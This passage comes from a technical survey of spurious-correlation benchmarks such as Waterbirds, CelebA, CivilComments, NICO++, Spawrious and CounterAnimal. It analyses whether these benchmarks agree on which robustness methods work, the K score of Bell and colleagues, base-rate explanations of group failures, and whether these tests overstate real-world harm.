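These results apply indirectly to CivilComments, because neither toxicity nor the mention of an identity group was among the 37 features. The features in each pair also agreed perfectly in training, whereas identity and toxicity are only weakly correlated in CivilComments. AI agents ran most of the experiments with limited checking, and the researcher in charge gave the overall account about an 80 percent chance of being right.

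### Robustness or familiarity

The CUB photographs have been public since 2011, the CelebA portraits since about 2014 and the finished Waterbirds images since 2019. A model's web training data could have included the original photographs of the test birds, perhaps with captions naming the species. The model could then recognize a particular albatross even when it is pasted into a forest. This would raise the worst-group score most, because recognizing the bird helps most in the minority groups, where the background is misleading.

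A model may have learned to recognize albatrosses from other pictures without having seen the test photograph itself. In that case it has learned the core feature, and if it correctly classifies an albatross in a forest, the success is real. But the success may be limited to subjects that are well represented in its training data. A radiologist using a similar network to read an unusual kind of scan could not assume that it would ignore misleading cues there too.

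Pretraining on a benchmark's images does not guarantee a good score. The version of CLIP that scored 31.5 percent was trained on about two billion image-text pairs, which may well have included some of the CUB photographs. A model could also, in principle, score well without such exposure, so neither a low score nor a high one shows how much exposure contributes.

Researchers could use new photographs to test whether a model's Waterbirds score depends on familiarity with the CUB photographs. They could photograph the same species after the model's training cutoff, paste the birds onto backgrounds with the published program, and compare the model's scores on the new and old birds. If the new photographs were equally clear, a large drop in score would suggest familiarity with the old ones. A second set, of species that are rare on the web, would test whether the model still ignores the background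 when it has had less training on the bird. Citybirds cannot be used for either test because it changes only the scenery and reuses the CUB photographs.

Tests on other datasets suggest that broad pretraining has not removed shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected mistakes that GPT-4o had made on questions about real images and kept 124 kinds that a misleading cue seemed to have caused. The best of 15 image-text models answered 37.1 percent of the resulting multiple-choice questions correctly. Because the questions started from a model's known errors, the figure measures how hard such cases are, not how common they are. Newer models may do better. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, including on kinds of cue absent from the fine-tuning data.

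## Whether the benchmarks agree on which methods work

Methods that do well on Waterbirds do not always do well on CelebA. Bell and colleagues began their study of benchmark validity with this observation. Using worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues, they calculated how strongly methods' scores correlate between datasets. The correlation was only mild between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of objects, animals and plants in six kinds of surroundings, such as grass, water or dim light. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++.

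### The comparison behind the finding

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on twelve datasets. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and retrained the best combination with three random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for seven methods, all with access to group labels. LISA blends pairs of training examples, MMD penalizes differences between the features of different groups, and classifier retraining (CRT) refits the last layer on balanced data.

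| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 37.6 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 37.8 |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.5 | 73.7 | 42.7 |
| MMD | 83.9 | 24.4 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| CRT | 79.7 | 87.2 | 71.1 | 43.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 23.7 |

Across the 19 methods in the full tables, the correlation coefficient is 0.38 between Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.45 between Waterbirds and CivilComments, and 0.72 between CelebA and CivilComments. CelebA therefore agrees more closely with CivilComments, a text benchmark, than with Waterbirds, the other image benchmark.

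With so few methods, a single one can change the result. Without MMD, the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA rises from 0.38 to 0.70. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme scores, is 0.59 with MMD included. "Mild" is a fair description of the correlation in the published scores, but the two benchmarks agree fairly well on most of the other methods.

MMD's failure on CelebA may still be genuine, because a related method shows the same pattern. *Rank2Replace* (2026) compares six existing methods, including CORAL, which also penalizes differences between feature distributions. CORAL scored 60.4 percent on Waterbirds, close to the best of the six, but 27.6 percent on CelebA, the lowest. By contrast, such methods did best on the generated dog pictures in *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), where a version of MMD with a small ResNet averaged 71.9 percent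 accuracy, compared with 63.5 for group DRO and 63.1 for ERM. But *Spawrious* defines groups as separate training sets with different mixes of dogs and scenery, so the methods used different groups than on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Last-layer retraining is weaker evidence that the benchmarks disagree than it first appears. NICO++ has up to 360 combinations of class and surroundings but only 8,726 validation photographs, or about 24 per combination. Balancing the groups by discarding photographs probably left too few to refit a layer that must distinguish 60 classes. Average accuracy also fell, from 84.5 percent with ERM to 75.6 percent, which supports this explanation. When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, the method balanced the 60 classes instead and had the highest score on both Waterbirds (89.0 percent) and NICO++ (38.0 percent). The correlation is −0.15 with last-layer retraining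 and 0.18 without it, so its negative sign depends on this one method.

Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is also very coarse. Four methods scored exactly 40.0 percent in all three runs, as one would expect if the worst group had only five or ten test photographs. Bell and colleagues rule out saturation as the cause of the disagreement because the methods' scores vary about as much on Waterbirds (a standard deviation of 6.2 points) as on NICO++ (5.8 points). However, noise from tiny test groups can also make scores vary.

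Its first place on Waterbirds is also partly due to the validation set it learns from, which is better balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues point out that the other three standard datasets they use have no such difference between training and validation sets.

Yang and colleagues offer a more general reason for disagreement, which is that datasets pose different problems. They balanced the training of the features and of the final layer separately, and averaged the change in worst-group accuracy over the datasets with each type of shift:

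| Main problem in the dataset | Balancing the features | Balancing the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare classes | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attributes | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attributes absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A method that corrects the final layer can therefore help a lot on Waterbirds but not at all on a dataset whose test images show unfamiliar surroundings. NICO++ is partly such a dataset, because some of its combinations of object and surroundings have no training images. Different results on datasets that differ in this way do not by themselves make either one a bad benchmark.

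### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues therefore ask for agreement only between benchmarks that test similar things. They set out three requirements:

1. ERM must fail on some group.
2. Different methods must receive different scores.
3. A benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The first requirement is that ERM fails on the benchmark, since otherwise the other methods have nothing to correct. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven datasets to compare nine methods for coping with new kinds of data, and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best specialized methods. Bell and colleagues measure failure by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, which is 23.6 points on CelebA but only 0.7 on a set of ImageNet pictures meant to test reliance on backgrounds.

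Bell and colleagues measure the second requirement by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. Waterbirds passes with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, but it is still of little use for comparing new methods because it can hardly rank the strongest ones. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) leaves Waterbirds out of its experiments because of its saturated scores, wrong labels and small training set.

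The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues argue that similarity depends on how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task. That added difficulty should vary with how often the attribute and label occur together, how easily the network can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the label. Mutual information, a common measure of how much the attribute and label reveal about each other, reflects only the first of these. If random noise completely hid the Waterbirds backgrounds, the mutual information would stay the same, even though no network could use the backgrounds to predict the label.

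### How K works

Their score, K, compares two networks of the same design. One is trained with ERM, and the other with a loss that gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land a weight of about 1.4. K is the logarithm of a ratio of likelihoods, known in statistics as a Bayes factor:

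$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the reweighted network, and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is the ordinary one. K is high if discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels in that group much more probable.

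Suppose the ERM network gives a gull in a forest a 20 percent chance of being a waterbird, and the reweighted network gives it 75 percent. The ratio is 3.75, and its natural logarithm is 1.32, the published K for Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues appear to average over the examples in the group, since a sum over hundreds of photographs would be far larger than the published values. If so, the reweighted network typically gives the right answer almost four times the probability that the ERM network does on Waterbirds, and about eleven times on CelebA.

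Bell and colleagues checked K on altered data where they knew which way it should move:

| Change to the data | Effect on K |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA | Rises |
| Noise in the background | Falls, if there is a correlation to exploit |
| Plain grey background | Falls, about as far as with complete noise |
| Noise on the bird | Rises |
| Randomly flipped attribute labels | K detects the correlation less well |

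The first four results are what the definition requires. The last is a practical weakness, because reweighting by wrong groups does not discourage the shortcut. Replacing the reweighted network with group DRO gave values of K that had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals, and changing the learning rate or batch size gave correlations above 0.9. These high correlations show that the order of the benchmarks is stable, but the individual values could still shift.

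### The values and the agreement test

To test the third requirement, Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in K. The last column of the table shows how much the correlation between method scores falls per unit of difference in K. A clearly positive number means agreement declines as the benchmarks become less similar. All columns except the first two and the last are in percentage points.

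| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups with ERM | Spread across methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
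| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | – | – |

K differs by 1.07 between Waterbirds and CelebA. The correlation between two benchmarks falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K, so theirs should be about 0.44 lower than that of two benchmarks with equal K. The theory therefore predicts much of the disagreement that prompted the study. The datasets with the highest and lowest K both consist of unaltered photographs, so K does not simply measure how artificial a dataset is.

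Bell and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet backgrounds fail all three requirements, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the third. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments pass all three, although Bell and colleagues reject CelebA for its gender labels. They give no numerical cut-offs. On the second requirement, Animals vs. Plants passes with a spread of 3.0 points and the ImageNet backgrounds fail with 2.2, a difference of only 0.8 points.

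### Weak points in the argument

K compares an ordinary network with a reweighted one, but reweighting by group also corrects for rare classes, so K can be high without any shortcut. CheXpert is the clearest case. The task is to predict whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and the groups combine that label with the patient's race and gender. The table gives worst-group accuracies in percent, which help separate the effect of shortcuts from that of rare classes. The scores come from Yang and colleagues, except the one for reweighting CheXpert by group, which comes from Bell and colleagues.

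| Dataset | K | ERM | Reweighted by class | Reweighted by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 57.6 | 69.6 | 89.7 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 41.7 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

On CheXpert, almost all the gain comes from balancing the classes, without using race or gender. On Waterbirds, most of it comes from balancing the groups. The two datasets have nearly the same K for different reasons, and both reasons apply to CelebA. Animals vs. Plants also suggests that K measures more than spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues built it with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, using photographs from Asia and Europe, and a simple classifier did no better than chance at telling the continents apart. If K measured only spurious correlation, it should be close to zero for this dataset, but it is 0.22.

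Another problem with the verdict on the ImageNet backgrounds is that the version in this comparison has no background labels, so its "groups" are simply its nine classes. Yang and colleagues report identical scores for ERM and reweighting on it, presumably because the classes are equally large and reweighting changes nothing. A K of about zero then follows from the test's setup and is little evidence of whether networks use the backgrounds.

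The agreement test rests on few data points. Each benchmark is compared with at most ten others, and each comparison is a correlation across about 20 methods. For 19 methods, a correlation of 0.38 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 0.7, even assuming the methods are independent. They aren't, because many of them reweight or resample the data. Since K measures how much reweighting helps, benchmarks with similar K will tend to give similar scores to all these methods, which makes some of the agreement automatic.

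Citybirds adds less independent evidence than a new benchmark would, because it reuses the Waterbirds script and birds, including the cut edges and presumably the mislabelled species. Both datasets have a K of 1.32, which shows that the score can stay the same when the backgrounds change. But because the datasets are so similar, their agreement can also steepen the Waterbirds line in the agreement test. They do differ in how much methods' scores vary, with twice as much variation on Citybirds. Reweighting scored highest on Citybirds, with 90.5 percent, while LISA scored highest on Waterbirds, with 87.0 percent, only 0.3 points ahead of reweighting.

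CivilComments meets the first two requirements, but the test of the third has hardly any basis. Bell and colleagues warn that a K from ResNet-50, their image network, cannot be compared with one from BERT, their text network. Because they judge the only other text benchmark, MultiNLI, invalid, they leave CivilComments out of their test of choosing methods. Yet a slope requires comparisons with at least two other benchmarks, so the 0.30 for CivilComments and the −0.04 that disqualifies MultiNLI must both include comparisons with image datasets, which Bell and colleagues rule out.

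### Choosing a method by the nearest K

Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on it. This requires group labels, which many practitioners don't have. To test the advice, they treated each of eight datasets in turn as new. One of these, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by geographic region. They compared the advice with two simpler rules. The first was to use the method with the highest average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. The second was to use the method with the highest average over the valid benchmarks, which was resampling. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in percent.

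| New dataset | Best on average, all benchmarks | Best on average, valid benchmarks | Best on the nearest benchmark | Nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 | Waterbirds |
| Coloured digits | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 | Coloured digits |
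| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 | NICO++ |
| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 | |

Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. The four outright wins were by 0.1 to 1.1 points over the next best rule, less than the sampling error of the image benchmarks. The largest, on Waterbirds, came from using its near-copy, Citybirds, as the nearest benchmark. On MetaShift, the rule did 7.7 points worse than resampling, and averaged over all eight datasets it did half a point worse than choosing resampling every time.

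Bell and colleagues found that reweighting, resampling, group DRO and CRT typically scored high and varied little between benchmarks. So a practitioner with group labels would probably lose little by skipping the calculation of K and trying these four methods on their own validation data.

### Evidence since the study

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the study or published a reply to it by December 2026. Related work supports its starting point, that results on one of these benchmarks need not carry over to another. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined methods for choosing a small, informative part of a training set. They asked whether the scores these methods give to training examples also identify the examples that break the usual pairing of label and attribute.

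Waterbirds results were an adequate guide to other datasets for some of the scores used to find rare pairings, but not for others. A score that counts how often a network learns an example and then forgets it had an average precision of 23.9 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7 percent for a random order. On MetaShift it barely beat chance, with 35.9 percent against 30.4. A score based on an example's distance from the centre of its class was also informative on Waterbirds but did no better than chance on CivilComments, with 37.3 percent against 38.2. Two other scores, based on the network's errors and its uncertainty, beat chance on all five datasets in this comparison.

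In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose a test of validity that, unlike the approach of Bell and colleagues, does not require benchmarks to agree with one another. If a dataset penalizes reliance on spurious cues, then models that score higher on data like their training data should not automatically score higher on the shifted data. The team audited leading benchmarks for generalization to new kinds of data and found that the two scores still rose together on most of them. They conclude that these benchmarks probably don't test spurious correlations properly.

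Averaging results over a whole test set may be part of the problem. In *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched the shifted test sets of widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of a test set, on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. A benchmark's average score can therefore hide a model's reliance on a shortcut even when many test examples reveal it.

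## Whether the results resemble synthetic or natural data

Researchers still report results on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments alongside results on coloured digits, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* did in October 2026. Whether the three datasets behave more like the digits or natural data depends on the property compared: how people made the inputs, how well the attribute alone predicts the label, how easily a network learns the attribute, or how much the correlation harms a model trained in the ordinary way. The datasets do not rank in the same order on all four.

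### What the attribute alone predicts

Waterbirds is a synthetic test when judged by its inputs, and *NICO++* (2023) lists it as one, alongside altered handwritten digits. CelebA and CivilComments are closer to natural data because their inputs are unaltered.

The group counts show how well the attribute predicts the label. Imagine a rule that sees only the attribute and gives whichever label is more common with it in training. If $n_{y,a}$ is the number of training examples with label $y$ and attribute $a$, and $n$ is the total, the rule's accuracy is

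$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a \max_y n_{y,a}.$$

On Waterbirds, the rule predicts "landbird" when the background is land and "waterbird" when it is water. It is correct on 3,498 of the 3,554 images with land backgrounds and 1,057 of the 1,241 with water backgrounds, or 95.0 percent overall. Always predicting "landbird" gives 76.8 percent, so using the background raises accuracy by 18 percentage points.

On CelebA, knowing a person's gender does not improve accuracy in predicting whether they are blond. Predicting that every woman is blond and every man is not would be right only 55.1 percent of the time, because three quarters of the women are not blond. Predicting "not blond" for everyone is right 85.1 percent of the time, and no rule based on gender alone does better. Identity mentions don't improve accuracy on CivilComments either. Flagging every comment that mentions an identity as toxic gives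 61.7 percent accuracy, while flagging nothing gives 88.7 percent. Knowing which of the eight identities a comment mentions would not help, since at most 32 percent of the test comments mentioning any one of them are toxic.

Training minimizes loss, however, and loss depends on confidence as well as on the final answer. A network that knows only a person's gender can lower its loss by being surer of "not blond" for men than for women. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If $H(y)$ is the lowest average loss possible with no information about the example, and $H(y \mid a)$ is the lowest possible with the attribute alone, the attribute removes a share

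$$1 - \frac{H(y \mid a)}{H(y)}$$

of the loss. The table gives this share for each dataset. The last column is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, in percentage points, as Bell and colleagues measured it. The other figures for the digits follow from the settings of Arjovsky and colleagues.

| Dataset | Always the most common label | Best attribute-only rule | Loss removed by the attribute | Spread across groups with ERM |
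|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | About 50% | 85% | 39% | 35.7 |
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 95.0% | 69% | 12.7 |
| CelebA | 85.1% | 85.1% | 14% | 23.6 |
| CivilComments (coarse groups) | 88.7% | 88.7% | 2% | 19.4 |

The cue in Waterbirds is more informative than the one in the coloured digits, yet ERM's accuracy varies less across groups on Waterbirds than on the other datasets, probably because pretrained networks already recognise birds well. The cue in CelebA removes a fifth as much of the loss as the cue in Waterbirds, but the spread in accuracy across groups is almost twice as large. The strength of the cue alone therefore cannot explain how badly ERM does.

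The amount of training data also affects the results, even on the digits. In one experiment, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* compared ERM on coloured digits with a reference network given the digits in grey. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69 percent on shifted data and the reference scored 82 percent. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90 and 93 percent, so the harm from colour shrank from 13 points to 3.

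### The correct use of base rates

In the CelebA training set, 24 percent of women and 2 percent of men are blond. Idrissi and colleagues describe this difference as the source of the spurious correlation. It is also a difference in base rates, so a classifier meant to maximize accuracy on such data should use it whenever the hair color is unclear.

Odds make this easy to see. If a certain look of hair is equally typical of blond men and blond women, and likewise of men and women who are not blond, then

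$$\frac{P(\text{blond} \mid \text{hair}, a)}{P(\text{not blond} \mid \text{hair}, a)} = \frac{P(\text{blond} \mid a)}{P(\text{not blond} \mid a)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{hair} \mid \text{blond})}{P(\text{hair} \mid \text{not blond})}.$$

In the CelebA training data, the odds of being labelled blond are 1 to 3.1 for a woman and 1 to 48 for a man. Suppose a photograph shows dark blond hair in warm light, a look ten times as common among people labelled blond as among the rest. The odds become 3.2 to 1 for a woman (a probability of 76 percent) and about 1 to 5 for a man (17 percent). An ideal classifier for the training distribution would therefore call the woman blond and the man not blond, though their hair looks the same.

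How much of the failure on blond men could this explain? Suppose each photograph yields one measurement of blondness, which is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and the class averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart for men and women alike. If $O_a$ is the odds against blond hair for gender $a$, the ideal classifier's accuracy on blond people of that gender is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln O_a}{d}\right),$$

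where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting $d$ to 2.7 brings the average accuracy close to the 95 percent that real networks reach. The table shows what follows for three classifiers that measure hair equally well and differ only in the base rates they use.

| Base rates the classifier uses | Average accuracy | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates for men and women | 95.3% | 82.3% | 46.6% |
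| One rate for everybody | 94.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Even odds | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

Without special tuning, ERM scored 41 percent on blond men in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 47 percent in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. Group DRO and last-layer retraining reached 88 to 89 percent. A model with one adjustable number and no simplicity bias comes close to all of these results. Of the 45 points between the first and last rows for blond men, 15 come from the general rarity of blond hair and 29 from gender, after rounding. Using gender raises average accuracy by less than one point.

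The agreement may be partly luck. Blond men tend to have shorter hair, so their photographs probably give less evidence of hair color, and some labels are wrong. Networks that fit every training photograph also do not handle uncertain evidence as the model assumes. But the calculation shows that a failure on blond men as large as the one observed can arise without any preference for simple features.

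More data from the same distribution would not prevent this kind of failure. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a classifier can minimize the true average loss on its training distribution, perform almost perfectly there, and still fail once the correlation changes. The proof concerns the best possible solution, so the objective and the data cause the failure, rather than the way gradient descent searches for a solution.

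Base rates can also matter on Waterbirds if the network can't reliably tell the two kinds of bird apart. The odds of "waterbird" are 1 to 62 on land and almost 6 to 1 on water. With $d = 3$, the same model gives 55 percent accuracy on waterbirds on land and 82 percent on landbirds on water, a gap at least as large as most published ones. An expert can confidently identify a gull in a clear photograph, so the uncertainty comes from the network and better training can remove it. At $d = 6$, accuracy on waterbirds on land rises to 99 percent even though the classifier still uses the background's base rates. On CelebA, by contrast, dark blond hair stays ambiguous however good the network is. This difference fits the finding of Izmailov and colleagues that better pretraining, without a refitted last layer, helped far more on Waterbirds than on CelebA.

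The argument also applies to part of the failure on CivilComments. Given the base rates in the test set, a remark whose wording is five times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones has a 70 percent probability of being toxic if it mentions Black people and 34 percent if it mentions Christians. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible overall would flag only the first. Harmless comments about Black people would then be wrongly flagged more often, which harms the people who write them.

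### Attempts to measure simplicity bias directly

An experiment can show that simplicity bias causes a failure only if it finds that the model relies on the cue more than base rates justify. Hermann and colleagues came closest to showing this, on Waterbirds. When the background was made more predictive, a small ResNet lost far more accuracy on images where the bird and background conflict than a statistically optimal classifier would. This is good evidence of excess reliance on the background, at least for that network. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison on CelebA or CivilComments.

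When Bell and colleagues obscured the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise, K fell, so the harm depends on whether the network can detect the background. But an ideal classifier would also stop using a background it couldn't detect, so the result can't distinguish simplicity bias from sensible use of evidence.

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the experiment on competing text features described earlier, measured the strength of every feature and found that models usually followed the stronger one. The competing features agreed perfectly in training, so base rates could not favour either, and the preference is a clean case of bias. The experiment did not include toxicity or identity mentions.

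A simple test could show whether base rates explain ERM's poor accuracy on blond men in CelebA, using only the scores of existing networks. Researchers could take a network whose last layer was refitted on balanced groups and add each gender's log odds of blond hair in the training data to its scores. If the balanced scores are well calibrated, the result is the best classifier for the training distribution that can be built from the network's evidence about hair. If this classifier did as badly on blond men as ERM does, base rates would account for the whole failure. If ERM did worse, the difference would need another explanation, such as simplicity bias or memorized training photographs.

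### Generated dogs

Images that look natural but come from a generator fall between painted digits and natural photographs. Lynch and colleagues made *Spawrious* by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery, with varied fur colour, pose and time of day. A second model wrote a caption for each picture, and a program discarded pictures whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". The dataset has 152,064 images. Because the generator draws the dog and its surroundings together, the dog has no cut edge around it, unlike the birds in Waterbirds.

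In the simpler kind of task, each breed has its own usual scenery, which appears in 97 percent of its images in one training set and 87 percent in another. The remaining images of every breed share one neutral background. A rule based only on scenery would be right 94 percent of the time in training, very close to the figure for Waterbirds. The test is harsher because each breed appears only in another breed's scenery, where the same rule is always wrong. The exception is the medium version's corgis, which appear on snow, a background absent from that version's training data. A small ResNet trained by ERM scored 66 to 72 percent on the three versions of this task, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It must have relied on the dogs to a large extent, even though the scenery was about as informative in training as the background in Waterbirds.

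In the other kind, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another. The background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds in training but indicates the wrong pair in the test. ERM scored 72.5 percent on the easy version, 51.4 on medium and 47.0 on hard. For a network trained on all the data together, breeds and backgrounds are related in the same way in all three versions. The versions differ only in which backgrounds they use, and that choice changes the score by about 25 points.

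Lynch and colleagues chose the versions of *Spawrious* by trying random combinations and checking how well ERM did, and they offer no theory of why some are harder. A score on *Spawrious* therefore measures how well a network handles combinations chosen for their difficulty. They also criticise Waterbirds and CelebA as nearly solved, and say that balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty. The results of Idrissi and colleagues, whom they cite, do not support the second claim. Balancing the classes by sampling gained 3 points on CelebA and less than one on Waterbirds.

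### Unedited animal photographs

CounterAnimal is closer to natural data, since it contains only real photographs of animals where people found them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it to test CLIP models in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. For each animal, they took the latest 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on all the remaining photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

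Accuracy dropped sharply when the background changed. The model used for the selection recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 percent on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8 percent in the sky to 41.8 percent in trees. The next table gives overall results for several CLIP models choosing among a thousand possible names.

| Image network | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
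|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (made the selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B (filtered) | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard group, including those not used in the selection, so the drops are not just noise in one model's predictions. Larger networks and cleaner pretraining data reduced the drops, but more data of the same quality did not reliably help.

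The selection method still inflates the drops in accuracy. The groups average about 130 to 160 photographs per animal, so accuracy on two equally easy backgrounds could differ by five points by chance. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes such differences larger. As expected, the model used to select the photographs has the largest drop. ImageNet models had smaller drops, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that CLIP has learned cues of its own. But the photographs were not selected for the failures of ImageNet models, and a collection selected that way might well reverse the comparison.

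Natural photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that separates the animal from its surroundings before classifying it. For two strong models, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed, so reliance on the background cannot be their only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked different parts of each image and similarly traced the errors to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. It also introduces a successor, COVAR, which systematically varies such factors for each kind of object.

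Because the backgrounds in Waterbirds are random within each class, any real difference in accuracy between waterbirds on land and on water must come from the background or its fit with the bird. This is an advantage over CounterAnimal, whose greater realism makes it harder to tell what causes a failure.

### The case that these tests overstate the harm

Almost every dataset discussed here was chosen because models fail on it. Sagawa and colleagues set the Waterbirds correlation to 95 percent and picked one of CelebA's 1,560 attribute pairs. A model's errors informed the construction of Spawrious and CounterAnimal, and WILDS left out shifts that did not appreciably reduce performance. These datasets show that such failures exist, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary task would produce one.

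Selection can also make natural data resemble a synthetic test. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) divides CelebA so that one part contains only blond men and women who are not blond, and the other part contains the rest. In the first part, gender perfectly predicts whether someone is blond, but the pairing is the opposite of the usual one. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* likewise samples Civil Comments so that an identity mention strongly predicts toxicity in the training data and the relation reverses in the test data. Both use real examples, but the relation between attribute and label is as artificial as in the coloured digits.

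Spurious cues that nobody has selected are probably weaker than selected ones, and weak cues seem to do less damage. In a theoretical analysis, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) finds that the fainter the spurious feature, the smaller the minority group must be to cause the same failure. O'Mahony and colleagues trained small networks to recognise squares, ovals and hearts whose position in the picture was correlated with their shape. When the correlation held for up to roughly two thirds of the training images, the networks did better on a fair test than networks trained without it, and only stronger correlations hurt. This result comes from a toy dataset, and they can only guess at the reason, but it may be relevant to CivilComments, where the link between identity and toxicity is also weak.

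The less curated datasets in the comparison by Bell and colleagues support the same conclusion, with K near zero on MetaShift and below zero on NICO++. Models can also fail on natural images for reasons other than spurious cues. *From What to How* (2025) identified over 220 failures of CLIP on ImageNet classes, with causes that included spurious visual cues, ambiguous words (a "crane" is a bird or a machine) and writing within the picture. CLIP handled spurious cues better than linear classifiers did, but it handled ambiguity and writing much worse.

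The broadest evidence for overstatement is a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Researchers train many models on the same data, then compare each model's accuracy on new examples of the same kind with its accuracy on shifted examples. On many benchmarks the two are related by

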